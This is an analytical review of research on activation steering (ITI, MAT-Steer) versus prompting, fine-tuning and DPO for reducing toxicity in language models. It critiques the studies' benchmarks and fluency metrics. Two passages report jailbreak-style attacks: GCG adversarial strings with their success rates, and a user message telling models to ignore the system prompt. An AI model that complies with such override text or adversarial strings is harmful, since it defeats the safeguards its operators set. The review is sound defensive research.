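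Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for text strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and on 82% with the model pretrained with more toxic text. Strong ITI lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The gap between the steered models is 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

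### Prompting, fine-tuning and preference training

Toxic pretraining data also helped the other methods. An instruction to be respectful barely changed the clean model's RTP score, but it lowered the score of the model with 10% toxic data from 46.08 to 24.84. Supervised fine-tuning on instruction data and DPO on ranked answers both worked better too:

| Share of 4chan data | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen, RTP | DPO: ToxiGen, RTP |
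|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27, 28.00 | 38.86, 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40, 26.21 | 33.91, 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62, 25.78 | 27.45, 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45, 25.81 | 26.88, 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20, 26.39 | 29.34, 15.97 |

Fine-tuning improved by only about two points, but DPO's RTP score more than halved as the toxic share of the pretraining data rose from 0% to 10%. Both methods did best at 10% or 15%, close to the share at which ITI did best. The benefit is therefore not specific to ITI, and it may not depend on a linear direction, since DPO doesn't use one.

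In their main comparison, Li, Chen and colleagues compare ITI on the model with 10% toxic data to fine-tuning and DPO on the clean model. Weak ITI easily beats them, with lower toxicity on both sets of prompts and lower cross-entropy. It also beats MEDA and INST, which label each pretraining text with its toxicity so that users can later prompt the model for non-toxic text. MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RTP, and INST scored 18.99 and 30.09.

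DPO compares much better with ITI when both are applied to a model with the same toxic pretraining. On the model with 10% toxic data, DPO scored 13.02 on RTP at a cross-entropy of 2.73. Interpolating between weak and medium ITI at that cross-entropy gives about 17.8. Only the strongest ITI setting had a lower RTP score than DPO, and its cross-entropy was 3.23. On ToxiGen, the same interpolation gives about 13.0 for ITI, less than half of DPO's 27.45.

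The training data may partly explain this split in the results. The probes were trained on ToxiGen, so ITI had an advantage on that test if its directions also came from ToxiGen. The fine-tuning and preference data were general and did not target toxicity. DPO might have done better on both tests if it had been trained on pairs of toxic and harmless answers.

### Other explanations

4chan posts are short, informal replies with their own slang, so they differ from C4 pages in style as well as toxicity. The models may have learned a direction for forum style that happens to predict toxicity, and steering against it would move the text away from that style and remove much of the abuse. Undoing the effect of the 4chan data can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with that data ended up less toxic than the clean model when both were steered. But a control with harmless forum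 posts, or with toxic text from another source, would show whether the effect comes from toxicity itself.

Steering could also have lowered the Perspective scores by making hostility less explicit instead of removing it. The researchers did not measure the fluency of the continuations. This omission matters most at the strongest setting, which produced the lowest score, 2.63, but raised perplexity by 84%.

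The models are small, with a billion parameters and fewer than 26 billion training tokens, while current models train on trillions. Even a filtered corpus of trillions of tokens could contain enough toxic text for a model to form a clear direction for toxicity. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found such thresholds for facts like which city is a country's capital. In a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, a nearly linear representation formed once the paired terms had appeared together in the training data about 4,000 times on average, compared with about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter model. If toxicity behaves similarly, adding toxic text would help large models less. But their study covered only three models and did not test toxicity.

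### Later and related evidence

Several studies support parts of the argument, but none of them varies the amount of raw toxic text and then applies ITI.

Two papers offer some independent support for the link between a clear direction and successful steering. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from different stages of its training. Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Concepts became steerable as they became easier to separate linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that properties of the activations used to build a steering vector correlate with how well the vector works.

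Even if a concept is present in the activations, it may be impossible to steer with a mean difference. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which tested 24 families of concepts, attributes this to directions that do not line up with the model's output, so better probes alone would not solve the problem.

Other researchers have found that removing all harmful text can make models less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and later fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, the model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Adding harmful material rewritten with explanations of its risks lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral education lowered it to 20.0%. In a follow-up, *When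 Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) again found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any fine-tuning. These results support exposing models to harmful subjects, though not necessarily as raw abuse.

Filtering works better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text relevant to weapons from the training data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. They suggest that exposure to bad data helps suppress tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge, but does not help suppress knowledge of facts.

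In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing medical tokens from the pretraining data made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, which seems to contradict the toxicity result. The researchers explain that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction wouldn't work for toxicity, because most words in toxic text also appear in harmless text.

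*IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes the opposite approach and suppresses the influence of toxic tokens during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than training without this suppression, and up to three times less than DPO. A model can therefore reach low toxicity without the extra toxic data.

### A baseline that depends on the training data

ITI's percentage reductions partly depend on the model's pretraining data. This could partly explain why ITI-c, at the same strength, worked much better on Gemma2-2B than on the other models in the LinEAS comparison. The developers of those models have not released their pretraining data, so outsiders can't test this explanation directly.

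Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal such differences either. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the version that ended on ordinary web text and the one that ended on safety-related text scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text version and by 24.0 in the safety-text version. This difference nearly disappeared when the last stage was a tiny fraction of pretraining. Lu and colleagues studied refusals under further training, not steering, but two models that look equally suitable for testing ITI could differ in a similar way.

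Even when every method is tested on the same model, the ranking can depend on that model's pretraining data. On the clean Olmo model, medium ITI beat DPO on both ToxiGen and RTP at almost the same cross-entropy. On the model pretrained with 10% toxic data, DPO had the better trade-off on RTP.

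## ITI against prompting and fine-tuning, on base and instruction-tuned models

Chatbot developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which can also change how well ITI works. Macocco and colleagues tested four models in both base and instruction-tuned form, and compared ITI and two other steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning.

All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. But steering was much less effective on the instruction-tuned models. It could barely get them to write about a chosen topic, though it usually still reduced their toxicity at least a little.

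### How they ran ITI and its rivals

The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion). Each model did two tasks. In the removal task, the models answered TET prompts, and each method had to keep the answers free of toxicity. In the injection task, the models responded to vague prompts such as "Describe a place", and each method had to make them write about one of 60 topics, such as carrots or golf.

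The method labelled ITI is ITI-c applied to the complete output of every attention layer. Macocco and colleagues trained the classifier on the last token of each text and shifted the output only at the last token in the sequence, which during generation means at each new token. They describe the shift vector as tangent to the classifier, but they presumably mean perpendicular to its decision boundary, as in ITI-c elsewhere, because a shift along the boundary would not change the classifier's output. CAA added the mean difference at the same layers, and Linear-AcT acted on the normalisation layers.

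The description of ITI doesn't give a strength or mention a search over strengths. In Apple's earlier tests, the best strength for ITI-c differed widely between models, so a single untuned value could easily suit only some of these eight models.

For toxicity, the steering methods learned from 356 toxic RTP texts, with scores above 0.875, and 379 harmless ones, with scores below 0.0275. Fine-tuning trained LoRA matrices in the attention blocks on 455 toxic prompts, each paired with a harmless continuation.

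Macocco and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings with a small search on some of the injection topics, not on toxicity. It is also unclear how long they trained, since the main text gives 30 steps and the appendix 30 epochs. If the batch size were eight, 30 steps would cover 240 examples, about half of the 455 pairs in the toxicity data, while 30 epochs would cover all the pairs thirty times. If they trained for only 30 steps, fine-tuning may have done worse than ITI because it had too little training.

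The prompting baseline puts one of ten instructions before each TET prompt, or in the system message of the instruction-tuned models. One instruction asks for text without any trace of misogyny, and another for the style of a wise person like Gandhi. All ten come from earlier work on sentence completion, and most ask the model to complete a text, which fits RTP's half-sentences better than TET's conversational requests.

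### How far to trust the judge

The 32-billion-parameter judge gave a text 0 for open toxicity, 1 for hints of toxicity and 2 for none, so higher scores are better. Its agreement with the human raters on 200 texts was 0.856 on linear kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

D is the average gap between two ratings of the same text. The judge and the humans differed by one point on 28 of the 200 texts and agreed on the rest, so their average gap was 0.14. With a kappa of 0.856, the average gap expected by chance must be 0.97. On a scale from 0 to 2, unrelated ratings with the same distribution differ by at most 1 point on average, and they reach that maximum only if half are 0 and half are 2. So the texts must have been mostly clear cases, with openly toxic and harmless ones about equally common. The high kappa shows that the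 judge recognises open abuse, but it is weaker evidence that the judge recognises politely worded prejudice.

The cheaper s-nlp classifier and the judge ranked the combinations of model and method almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The two are therefore unlikely to differ much on the winner on TET, even if their rates differ.

Neither grader penalizes meaningless text. The judge's instructions were to ignore coherence and relevance, so such text gets a perfect score of 2 if it contains no insults.

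### ITI removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues plot the scores for each model and method but don't tabulate them, and they describe which methods did better without giving figures. For toxicity removal, they report that all three steering methods, including ITI, scored above prompting and fine-tuning, often by a significant margin. They describe their main findings as generally consistent across the models, although steering became less effective as Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

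This fits the results from the small Olmo models, where ITI at every strength reduced toxicity more than an instruction to be respectful did. But on TruthfulQA, few-shot prompting beat ITI on LLaMA-7B.

The result for fine-tuning is less certain because of the doubts about its settings. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. Preference training, which also uses bad answers, did much better than supervised fine-tuning on the Olmo models with toxic pretraining data. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that automatically optimised prompts might do better than their simple ones.

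A larger gap in the evidence is that the study, which is about the trade-off between effectiveness and fluency, does not show how much fluency ITI lost while removing toxicity. Its fluency scores come from the injection task. The researchers also used that task for the quality measures that take less compute, because the TET prompts already made the text somewhat monotonous and unnatural. The judge's safety training also often stopped it from rating whether answers to TET prompts followed the instruction.

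On the injection task, the base models lost a lot of fluency whenever steering succeeded, partly because they repeated themselves. For example, Linear-AcT made SmolLM3 write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. If steering against toxicity also caused this kind of repetition, the judge would have rated the output harmless, and part of ITI's lead over prompting would come from repetitive text.

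### Weak steering or little toxicity to remove

On instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised the injection scores above those of the unmodified models, and most of the steered text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. When asked to imagine a world, a steered model described a convincing one but left out the target topic.

According to the study's abstract, steering is far less effective on instruction-tuned models than on base models. The detailed results support this for injection, but the difference was less marked for toxicity.

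A smaller improvement in toxicity need not mean weaker steering, because instruction-tuned models often write less toxic text to begin with. One way to allow for this is to measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{steered}} - s_{\text{original}}}{2 - s_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose that steering raises a base model's score from 1.0 to 1.5 and an instruction-tuned model's from 1.8 to 1.9. The first gain is five times larger, but steering removes half of the toxicity score's shortfall in both models (g = 0.5). Macocco and colleagues do not report this share, so readers can't tell from the written results whether a small gain reflects weak steering or a small initial shortfall.

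The injection task doesn't have this problem. An unmodified model asked to describe a place will rarely mention carrots, so almost the whole scale is available for improvement, and steering still had little effect.

The remaining explanations are that instruction tuning may make models harder to steer, or that the shift may have been too small. The second is plausible because the steered text stayed as fluent as before, which suggests that the shift could have been larger. Macocco and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger biases that are harder to change, but an untuned steering strength could also explain why steering had less effect on them. Testing a range of strengths on the base and instruction-tuned versions would show which explanation is right.

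In the original truthfulness tests, ITI improved the combined score more on Alpaca and Vicuna, both instruction-tuned, than on their base model, LLaMA-7B. These earlier results do not suggest that instruction-tuned models generally resist ITI. That version of ITI used selected heads, the mean difference and a tuned strength. Alpaca and Vicuna date from 2023 and had much lighter instruction tuning than Qwen3.

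The evidence on toxicity is mixed. In *CausalDetox*, standard ITI reduced toxicity less on Vicuna-7B than on LLaMA-3-8B, but the method steered half as many heads in Vicuna, and the two models differ in more than instruction tuning. Basile and colleagues halved Mistral-7B-Instruct's toxic answers on TET by reversing 32 heads.

Instruction tuning can make a model easier to steer. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), models chose which software tool to call, and replacing activations changed the outputs of instruction-tuned models more than those of base models. In the last steered layer, the instruction-tuned models' steering directions also lined up 1.5 to 1.9 times more closely with the output vector of the target token. Instruction tuning often trains tool choice directly, which may explain why this result differs from the one for writing about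 carrots.

### Why perplexity misses broken text

Most steering research relies mainly on perplexity to check fluency. Macocco and colleagues used another model, OLMo2-13B, to compute the perplexity of the generated texts and compared the results with the judge's fluency ratings. Across 48 combinations (eight models, each unmodified or under one of five methods), the rank correlation was zero.

One reason is that a repeated phrase becomes very easy to predict. Suppose a text of 100 tokens starts with five that the scoring model gives a probability of 1% each. The text then repeats those five tokens until the end, and the scoring model gives every repeated token a probability of 90%. The perplexity is

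$$\exp\left(\frac{5 \times 4.61 + 95 \times 0.105}{100}\right) \approx 1.4$$

which is far lower than for any ordinary paragraph.

The opposite error also occurs. A short or unusual sentence can have high perplexity even if it is perfectly well written. Macocco and colleagues print five generated texts with their perplexities. The last column gives each text's type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, counted from the printed texts:

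| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The meaningless loop has the best perplexity and the question about the carrot has the worst. But the loop's type-token ratio is far lower than that of any other text. Across the 48 combinations, the type-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the judge's fluency ratings.

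That figure probably overstates how well the ratio would work for detoxification, because the judge's instructions gave repetition as an example of poor fluency, and repetition was the typical failure on the injection task. The ratio can't detect varied nonsense, since a list of random words has a ratio of 1. It also falls as texts get longer, because words like "the" and "of" recur, so it should only be used to compare texts of similar length.

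Perplexity can rise as text becomes more repetitive. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token of Gemma2-2B's answers away from toxicity, perplexity rose sharply and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.91 to 0.68. Perplexity and repetition may have increased together because the researchers penalised repeated tokens during generation, which makes perfect loops less likely. Perplexity can rise as one method damages one model even when the correlation across many models and methods is zero. But that zero correlation does make perplexity a poor basis for deciding which of several methods produces better text.

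### Which results for ITI depend on it

The criticism applies directly to perplexity measured on a model's own output. A steered model can't improve its score by repeating itself when it is predicting fixed text, such as Wikipedia sentences. The fixed-text limits in the Activation Transport and DSAS comparisons and the cross-entropy in the Olmo experiments are therefore still valid checks on the model's predictions.

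The claim that ITI-c cut toxicity 5.6-fold on Gemma2-2B with little loss of fluency is more open to doubt. Rodríguez and colleagues measured a 7% rise in perplexity on fixed Wikipedia text, but they checked the continuations mainly with a separate perplexity score, which any repetitive loops would have lowered. They also measured Self-BLEU, but this compares different texts with one another and can miss repetition within a single text. Nguyen and colleagues reused these perplexities for ITI-c, so their comparison has the same weakness.

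Skifstad and colleagues found that, among four steering methods with similar toxicity rates on Llama3-8B, ITI produced the continuations with the highest perplexity. This suggests that ITI damaged the text most, but the other three methods could have had lower perplexity because their text was more repetitive. DeStein's advantage in fluency over DExperts is also measured by perplexity, so repetition could explain it too.

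The DSAS comparison reports reductions of 35% to 62% for ITI-c but no measure of the answers' fluency. Four of the six researchers who criticized perplexity, including Rodríguez, had also worked on Activation Transport. Researchers have continued to use perplexity. In September 2026, Fereidouni and colleagues ranked their gates partly by curves of toxicity against perplexity.

*CausalDetox* is the main exception, because it used a language model to rate the fluency of the continuations. ITI lowered the fluency rating in eleven of twelve comparisons and cut the toxicity score by 17% on average. The most carefully checked ITI results are therefore among its smallest reductions in toxicity, but they also come from different models, prompts and graders than the larger reductions.

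### AxBench and the case for prompting

The best-known evidence that prompting beats steering comes from AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025. It tests injection: an instruction-tuned Gemma model has to answer ordinary requests while working in a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees. A language model rates the concept, fluency and relevance to the request from 0 to 2, and AxBench combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

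$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}} + 1/s_{\text{request}}}$$

The formula penalises a method heavily for failing at any of the three, so a model that just repeats the concept does badly. A text rated 2, 2 and 0.5 scores only 1.0, although its ordinary average is 1.5.

The method most similar to ITI in AxBench's results is a mean-difference vector, which scored between 0.16 and 0.32, compared with 0.70 to 1.08 for prompting. AxBench did not test removing a concept, so its results can't show which method is better at reducing toxicity.

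Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, extended the benchmark to removal. They trained steering vectors with pairs of answers that did and did not contain a concept, then reversed each vector to suppress the concept in answers to requests that invited it. For suppression, they replaced the concept rating s with 2 − s. The 2B and 9B models have results for two layers each, and the table gives the layer where their vector did better:

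| Model | Adding: prompt, steering | Suppressing: prompt, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.698, 0.756 | 1.397, 1.205 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.075, 0.892 | 1.447, 1.100 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.486, 1.230 | 1.297, 1.035 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.547, 1.269 | 1.258, 1.031 |

Prompting was better at removing concepts from all four models. This seems to contradict the toxicity result of Macocco and colleagues, but the two experiments differ. The suppression score includes fluency and relevance, which the toxicity score doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write an instruction for each concept, while the toxicity study used ten general instructions. All the models in the table are also instruction-tuned, and such models follow prompts well.

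The ranking changed when users tried to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues gave the models 20 formal rules, then had the user's message tell them to ignore the system prompt. On the 12B model, prompting scored 0.427 at best and steering scored 0.870. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.275 and 0.734. Larger models followed the user's override more readily, but the user's text could not remove the steering vector.

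This may help reconcile the two studies. TET consists of prompts selected for drawing toxic answers, so an instruction to be polite has to counteract the user's text. If this explains the difference, steering outperforms prompting mainly when users provoke the model, and prompting may be enough for ordinary requests. Neither study tested this on toxicity directly.

### Newer tests of steering against prompting

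Steering has caught up with prompting on some injection tasks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method beat prompting on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion with all three models it tried, but that prompting is still the strongest method on AxBench. Its method beat mean-difference steering on AxBench by 75% to 151%, so comparing prompting with only a plain mean difference understates how well steering can work.

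Sparse autoencoders had done poorly on AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought their performance close to that of LoRA fine-tuning by choosing and labelling the autoencoders' features with a supervised procedure. The low original scores were therefore partly due to how researchers had picked the steering directions.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) provides evidence that instruction-tuned models do not resist steering. It trained interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations and tested them on inducing personality traits. The best version, which acts on all layers and adapts its strength to each activation, beat prompting on all three instruction-tuned models. A constant shift in every layer, which is closer to ITI, beat prompting on two of them. Neither version is ITI, since both learn their directions from the effect of prompts.

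Studies of toxicity removal mostly favour steering, in agreement with Macocco and colleagues:

- *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steered GPT-2 along single features from a sparse autoencoder. At high strength, one feature brought toxicity close to zero and beat both prompting and DPO. GPT-2 has no instruction tuning, so prompting was a weak opponent. Switching features off altogether had less effect, lowering the toxicity score by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma.
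- *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) converts prompts into steering vectors, so that the two methods start from the same instruction. Steering controlled the model better and held up better under attack. The paper attributes this to stronger attention to the harmful parts of a question, which made the model refuse more often. Refusing harmful requests is a broader goal than avoiding toxic language.
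- Eshraghi and colleagues refined their prompt over several rounds, which makes it a stronger opponent. On two base models, their gated steering still changed toxicity more than the prompt did, once it could act on more than a small share of tokens.

The last study also measured how each method affected ordinary answers from Gemma2-2B. Two language-model judges compared these with the unmodified model's answers, and preferred the prompted ones in 42% and 46% of cases. They preferred the answers about as often when every token was steered (43% and 45%), although those answers had much higher perplexity (41.2 compared with 23.5) and more repetition. When only the half of the tokens furthest towards the toxic side were steered, the judges preferred the steered answers in 57% and 56% of cases.

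None of these newer toxicity studies compares prompting with ITI itself. The direct evidence that ITI beats prompting comes from Macocco and colleagues, who used ITI-c without selecting heads, and from the Olmo experiments, which included head selection but covered only small base models.

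## Reducing toxicity while changing other traits: MAT-Steer

The comparisons so far cover only steering against toxicity. Developers usually want to change several traits at once, for example to make a model less toxic, more truthful and less biased. If they compute a separate shift for each trait and add the shifts together, the shifts can counteract each other.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, tried to prevent this with MAT-Steer, which learns a separate vector and gate for each trait. In tests on three models, ITI raised the scores for all three traits on every model by 1 to 6 percentage points, and MAT-Steer raised them by 6 to 12. But the toxicity score almost certainly measures how well a model recognises toxic statements, not how toxic its own writing is.

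### How shifts cancel

Suppose that the shift (1, 0) makes a model less toxic and the shift (−0.6, 0.8) makes it more truthful. Both have length 1, and their sum is (0.4, 0.8). The dot product of this sum with each original shift gives the part that survives. It is 0.4 in both cases, so each shift keeps only 40% of its effect along its own direction. For any two shifts of length 1,

$$(v_1 + v_2)\cdot v_1 = 1 + v_1\cdot v_2$$

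When two shifts are at right angles, adding one doesn't change how far the activations move along the other. If two shifts of length 1 point partly the same way, with a dot product of 0.6, adding both moves the activations 160% as far as intended along each.

A higher strength can make up for the loss. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives (1, 2), which restores both shifts in full. But this vector has a length of 2.24, compared with 1.41 for two shifts at right angles, and larger shifts tend to damage the text more.

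Another option is to force the vectors to form a right angle. Replacing the truthfulness shift with (0, 1) gives a sum of (1, 1), which keeps all of the toxicity shift but only 20% of the original truthfulness shift. This helps only if the new direction also makes the model more truthful. Such a direction isn't guaranteed to exist, but it may, because activations have thousands of dimensions.

### A gate for each trait

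MAT-Steer changes the attention output a of a single layer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues chose by a search. For T traits it computes

$$f(a) = a + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t(a)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(a) = \sigma(w_t\cdot a + b_t)$$

and then rescales the result to the original length of a. Here θ_t is the vector for trait t, and G_t is a gate between 0 and 1, as in DSAS. If a token's toxicity gate is 0.9 and its truthfulness gate is 0.1, the two shifts from the example add up to (0.84, 0.08). The toxicity shift keeps 0.84 of its intended 0.9. The gates therefore avoid most of the conflict when different tokens need different corrections, but not when one token needs both.

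DSAS trains its gates separately from the shift. MAT-Steer trains gates and vectors together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}} + \lambda_{\text{pos}}\sum G_t^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\sum |G_t| + \lambda_{\text{ortho}}\sum_{t\neq t'}\cos^2(\theta_t,\theta_{t'})$$

The first term, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the whole distribution of steered activations for undesired responses with that of activations for desired ones, not only their averages. The second term penalises open gates on desired responses, which need no correction. The third penalises them on undesired responses, so that a gate opens only where it helps enough to justify the penalty. The last term pushes the vectors towards right angles, where a pair contributes nothing to the sum. A pair with a cosine of −0.6 contributes 0.36 each time it appears.

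Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues tested these terms on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B but did not repeat the test for toxicity. The first term alone raised the score from 49.9% to 53.8%. Adding the right-angle penalty gave 54.4%, the penalty on desired responses 55.5%, and the sparsity penalty 56.7%. The complete method reached 61.9%. The right-angle penalty, which targets interference between vectors most directly, added the least in this test, 0.6 points.

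### ITI beside MAT-Steer and fine-tuning

The three tests were TruthfulQA for truthfulness, ToxiGen for toxicity, and BBQ for bias. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Each cell gives the three scores in that order, and higher is better. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability that the model assigns to true answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B |
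|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.91, 48.10, 51.77 | 51.20, 49.97, 53.13 | 54.06, 52.27, 56.71 |
| In-context learning | 55.32, 51.26, 56.46 | 54.47, 55.37, 57.24 | 57.12, 55.65, 58.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.02, 55.51, 57.29 | 58.26, 56.45, 59.65 | 56.52, 57.76, 60.78 |
| DPO | 56.10, 55.94, 57.51 | 56.83, 56.11, 57.37 | 59.56, 55.45, 60.43 |
| ITI | 52.68, 52.55, 53.45 | 52.57, 52.06, 54.56 | 58.09, 58.15, 59.74 |
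| MAT-Steer | 61.94, 57.59, 60.32 | 62.42, 57.82, 61.25 | 64.36, 60.41, 62.59 |

On the two Llama models, both kinds of fine-tuning beat ITI on every test. On Qwen, ITI scores slightly higher than both on ToxiGen.

ITI's Qwen score of 58.15% on ToxiGen is doubtful, because another table in the paper may report the same experiment with a score of 55.92%. That table compares ways of choosing which tokens to steer, supposedly on Llama-3.1-8B, but the scores for its unmodified model are Qwen's, and its row for steering every token matches ITI's Qwen results on TruthfulQA and BBQ exactly. If the two rows do come from the same experiment, one of the ToxiGen figures is wrong, and with the lower one ITI would score below supervised fine-tuning. The table's MAT-Steer row comes from Llama, so its comparison of token choices mixes two models.

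Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues also tuned ITI less than MAT-Steer. They kept the ITI settings that earlier work had used for TruthfulQA, but searched for MAT-Steer's layer and penalty weights on development data. Good settings vary from model to model, so the earlier settings probably don't suit all three models.

Interference may also partly explain why ITI did worse. Every method learned from the combined training data, so ITI probably used one direction as a compromise between three traits. Training ITI only on ToxiGen would have shown how much this compromise worsened its results, but the paper does not include that run.

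The closest evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 scored each method's answers on these traits. As the number of traits grew from one to four, MAT-Steer's winning margin over ITI increased by about nine points. This fits the idea that a single direction works poorly for many aims, though toxicity was not one of the traits tested. The comparison also averages the five scores, so an answer can score higher for being longer or more complicated.

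Combining MAT-Steer with DPO fine-tuning worked better than using either alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.94% on ToxiGen with DPO, 57.59% with MAT-Steer, and 63.09% with both. The fine-tuning may have been too brief to show its full effect, since the paper specifies "10 iterations" with a batch size of 16. If an iteration means one batch, the model was trained on only 160 examples.

### Recognising toxic text and avoiding it

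According to the MAT-Steer paper, ToxiGen tests whether a model avoids generating toxic output. But the paper reports multiple-choice accuracy, for which the model picks one of several given answers and writes no text.

The paper does not include the question. *Orca 2* (2023) used a multiple-choice version of ToxiGen in which the model had to classify each statement as toxic or benign. Hartvigsen and colleagues built the dataset for a similar purpose, detecting hate speech. The Olmo experiments instead scored models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts. A gain in accuracy on ToxiGen and a reduction in toxicity on ToxiGen are therefore results from different tests.

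If there are two labels and about half of the statements are toxic, guessing scores about 50%. The unmodified models in the table score close to that, and MAT-Steer's best result is 60.41%. Several larger models had already passed 84% at classifying ToxiGen statements in 2024, so even the best steered model recognised toxicity poorly.

A constant shift can improve such a score without improving the model's ability to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Suppose that the model's label depends on a linear score w·x + b, and it answers "toxic" when the score is above zero. Adding a shift v to every activation gives

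$$w\cdot(x+v) + b = (w\cdot x + b) + w\cdot v$$

so every statement's score changes by the same amount. If two toxic statements score −0.5 and −1 and two benign ones score −2 and −3, the model calls all four benign and gets half of them right. Adding 1.5 to every score makes all four answers correct, although the order of the statements has not changed. Later layers are not linear, so this is a simplification, but it shows how ITI could gain accuracy by making the model readier to answer "toxic". That readiness has no obvious effect on what the model writes in a story or a reply.

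The training data create a similar problem. MAT-Steer learns from desired and undesired responses to each question. In a labelling task, the desired response is presumably the correct label, even if the statement is hateful. The resulting vector would point from wrong labels to right ones, rather than from toxic text to harmless text as in the detoxification experiments.

A shift of the second kind could even make a model worse at recognizing toxic text while reducing how much of it the model writes. The shift moves the activations for toxic text towards those for harmless text, so later layers may treat a hateful statement as harmless.

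*Eureka* (2024) tested the same models on recognizing and generating toxic text. The models classified 8,960 ToxiGen statements. They also wrote continuations of 1,550 statements, which GPT-4 rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. Mistral Large and an earlier version of GPT-4 were among the more accurate at recognition but wrote the most toxic continuations. Claude models and Gemini 1.5 Pro were much less accurate, mostly because they often refused to classify the statements, yet their continuations averaged below 1.5. These models are old and were not steered, but the results show that a model's accuracy at recognizing toxic text is a poor predictor of how toxic its own text will be.

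### Traits that nobody meant to change

MAT-Steer's experiments measure the traits the method was trained to improve, but steering can also change traits that are not in the training data.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for such changes on 17 datasets and three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested five steering methods, including CAA, but not ITI. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

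$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where P is the set of datasets for traits other than the target and y_d is the score on dataset d. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. Changes of +6, −6 and 0 points average to zero, but give an entanglement of 4.9. The measure also counts an unintended improvement as a side effect.

Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgements. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Many toxicity experiments with ITI use MMLU to check for side effects, but MMLU is closer to the reasoning tests than to the social and political ones, so it may miss the largest changes.

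One of the targets was explicit bias, which Siu and colleagues measured by asking models whether they agreed with ToxiGen statements. This is another multiple-choice use of the dataset, and it tests expressed opinions instead of free writing. With one method that steers only some prompts, reducing the bias that BBQ measures could worsen Qwen-2.5-7B's answers on ToxiGen. MAT-Steer and ITI improved both scores on a Qwen model of the same size, so the two traits don't necessarily conflict. But those two methods had training data for both traits, while Siu and colleagues steered one trait at a time.

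Steering only when a prompt passes a threshold reduced side effects for most targets, but it worked poorly for bias. The researchers suggest that questions about bias look too much like the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold.

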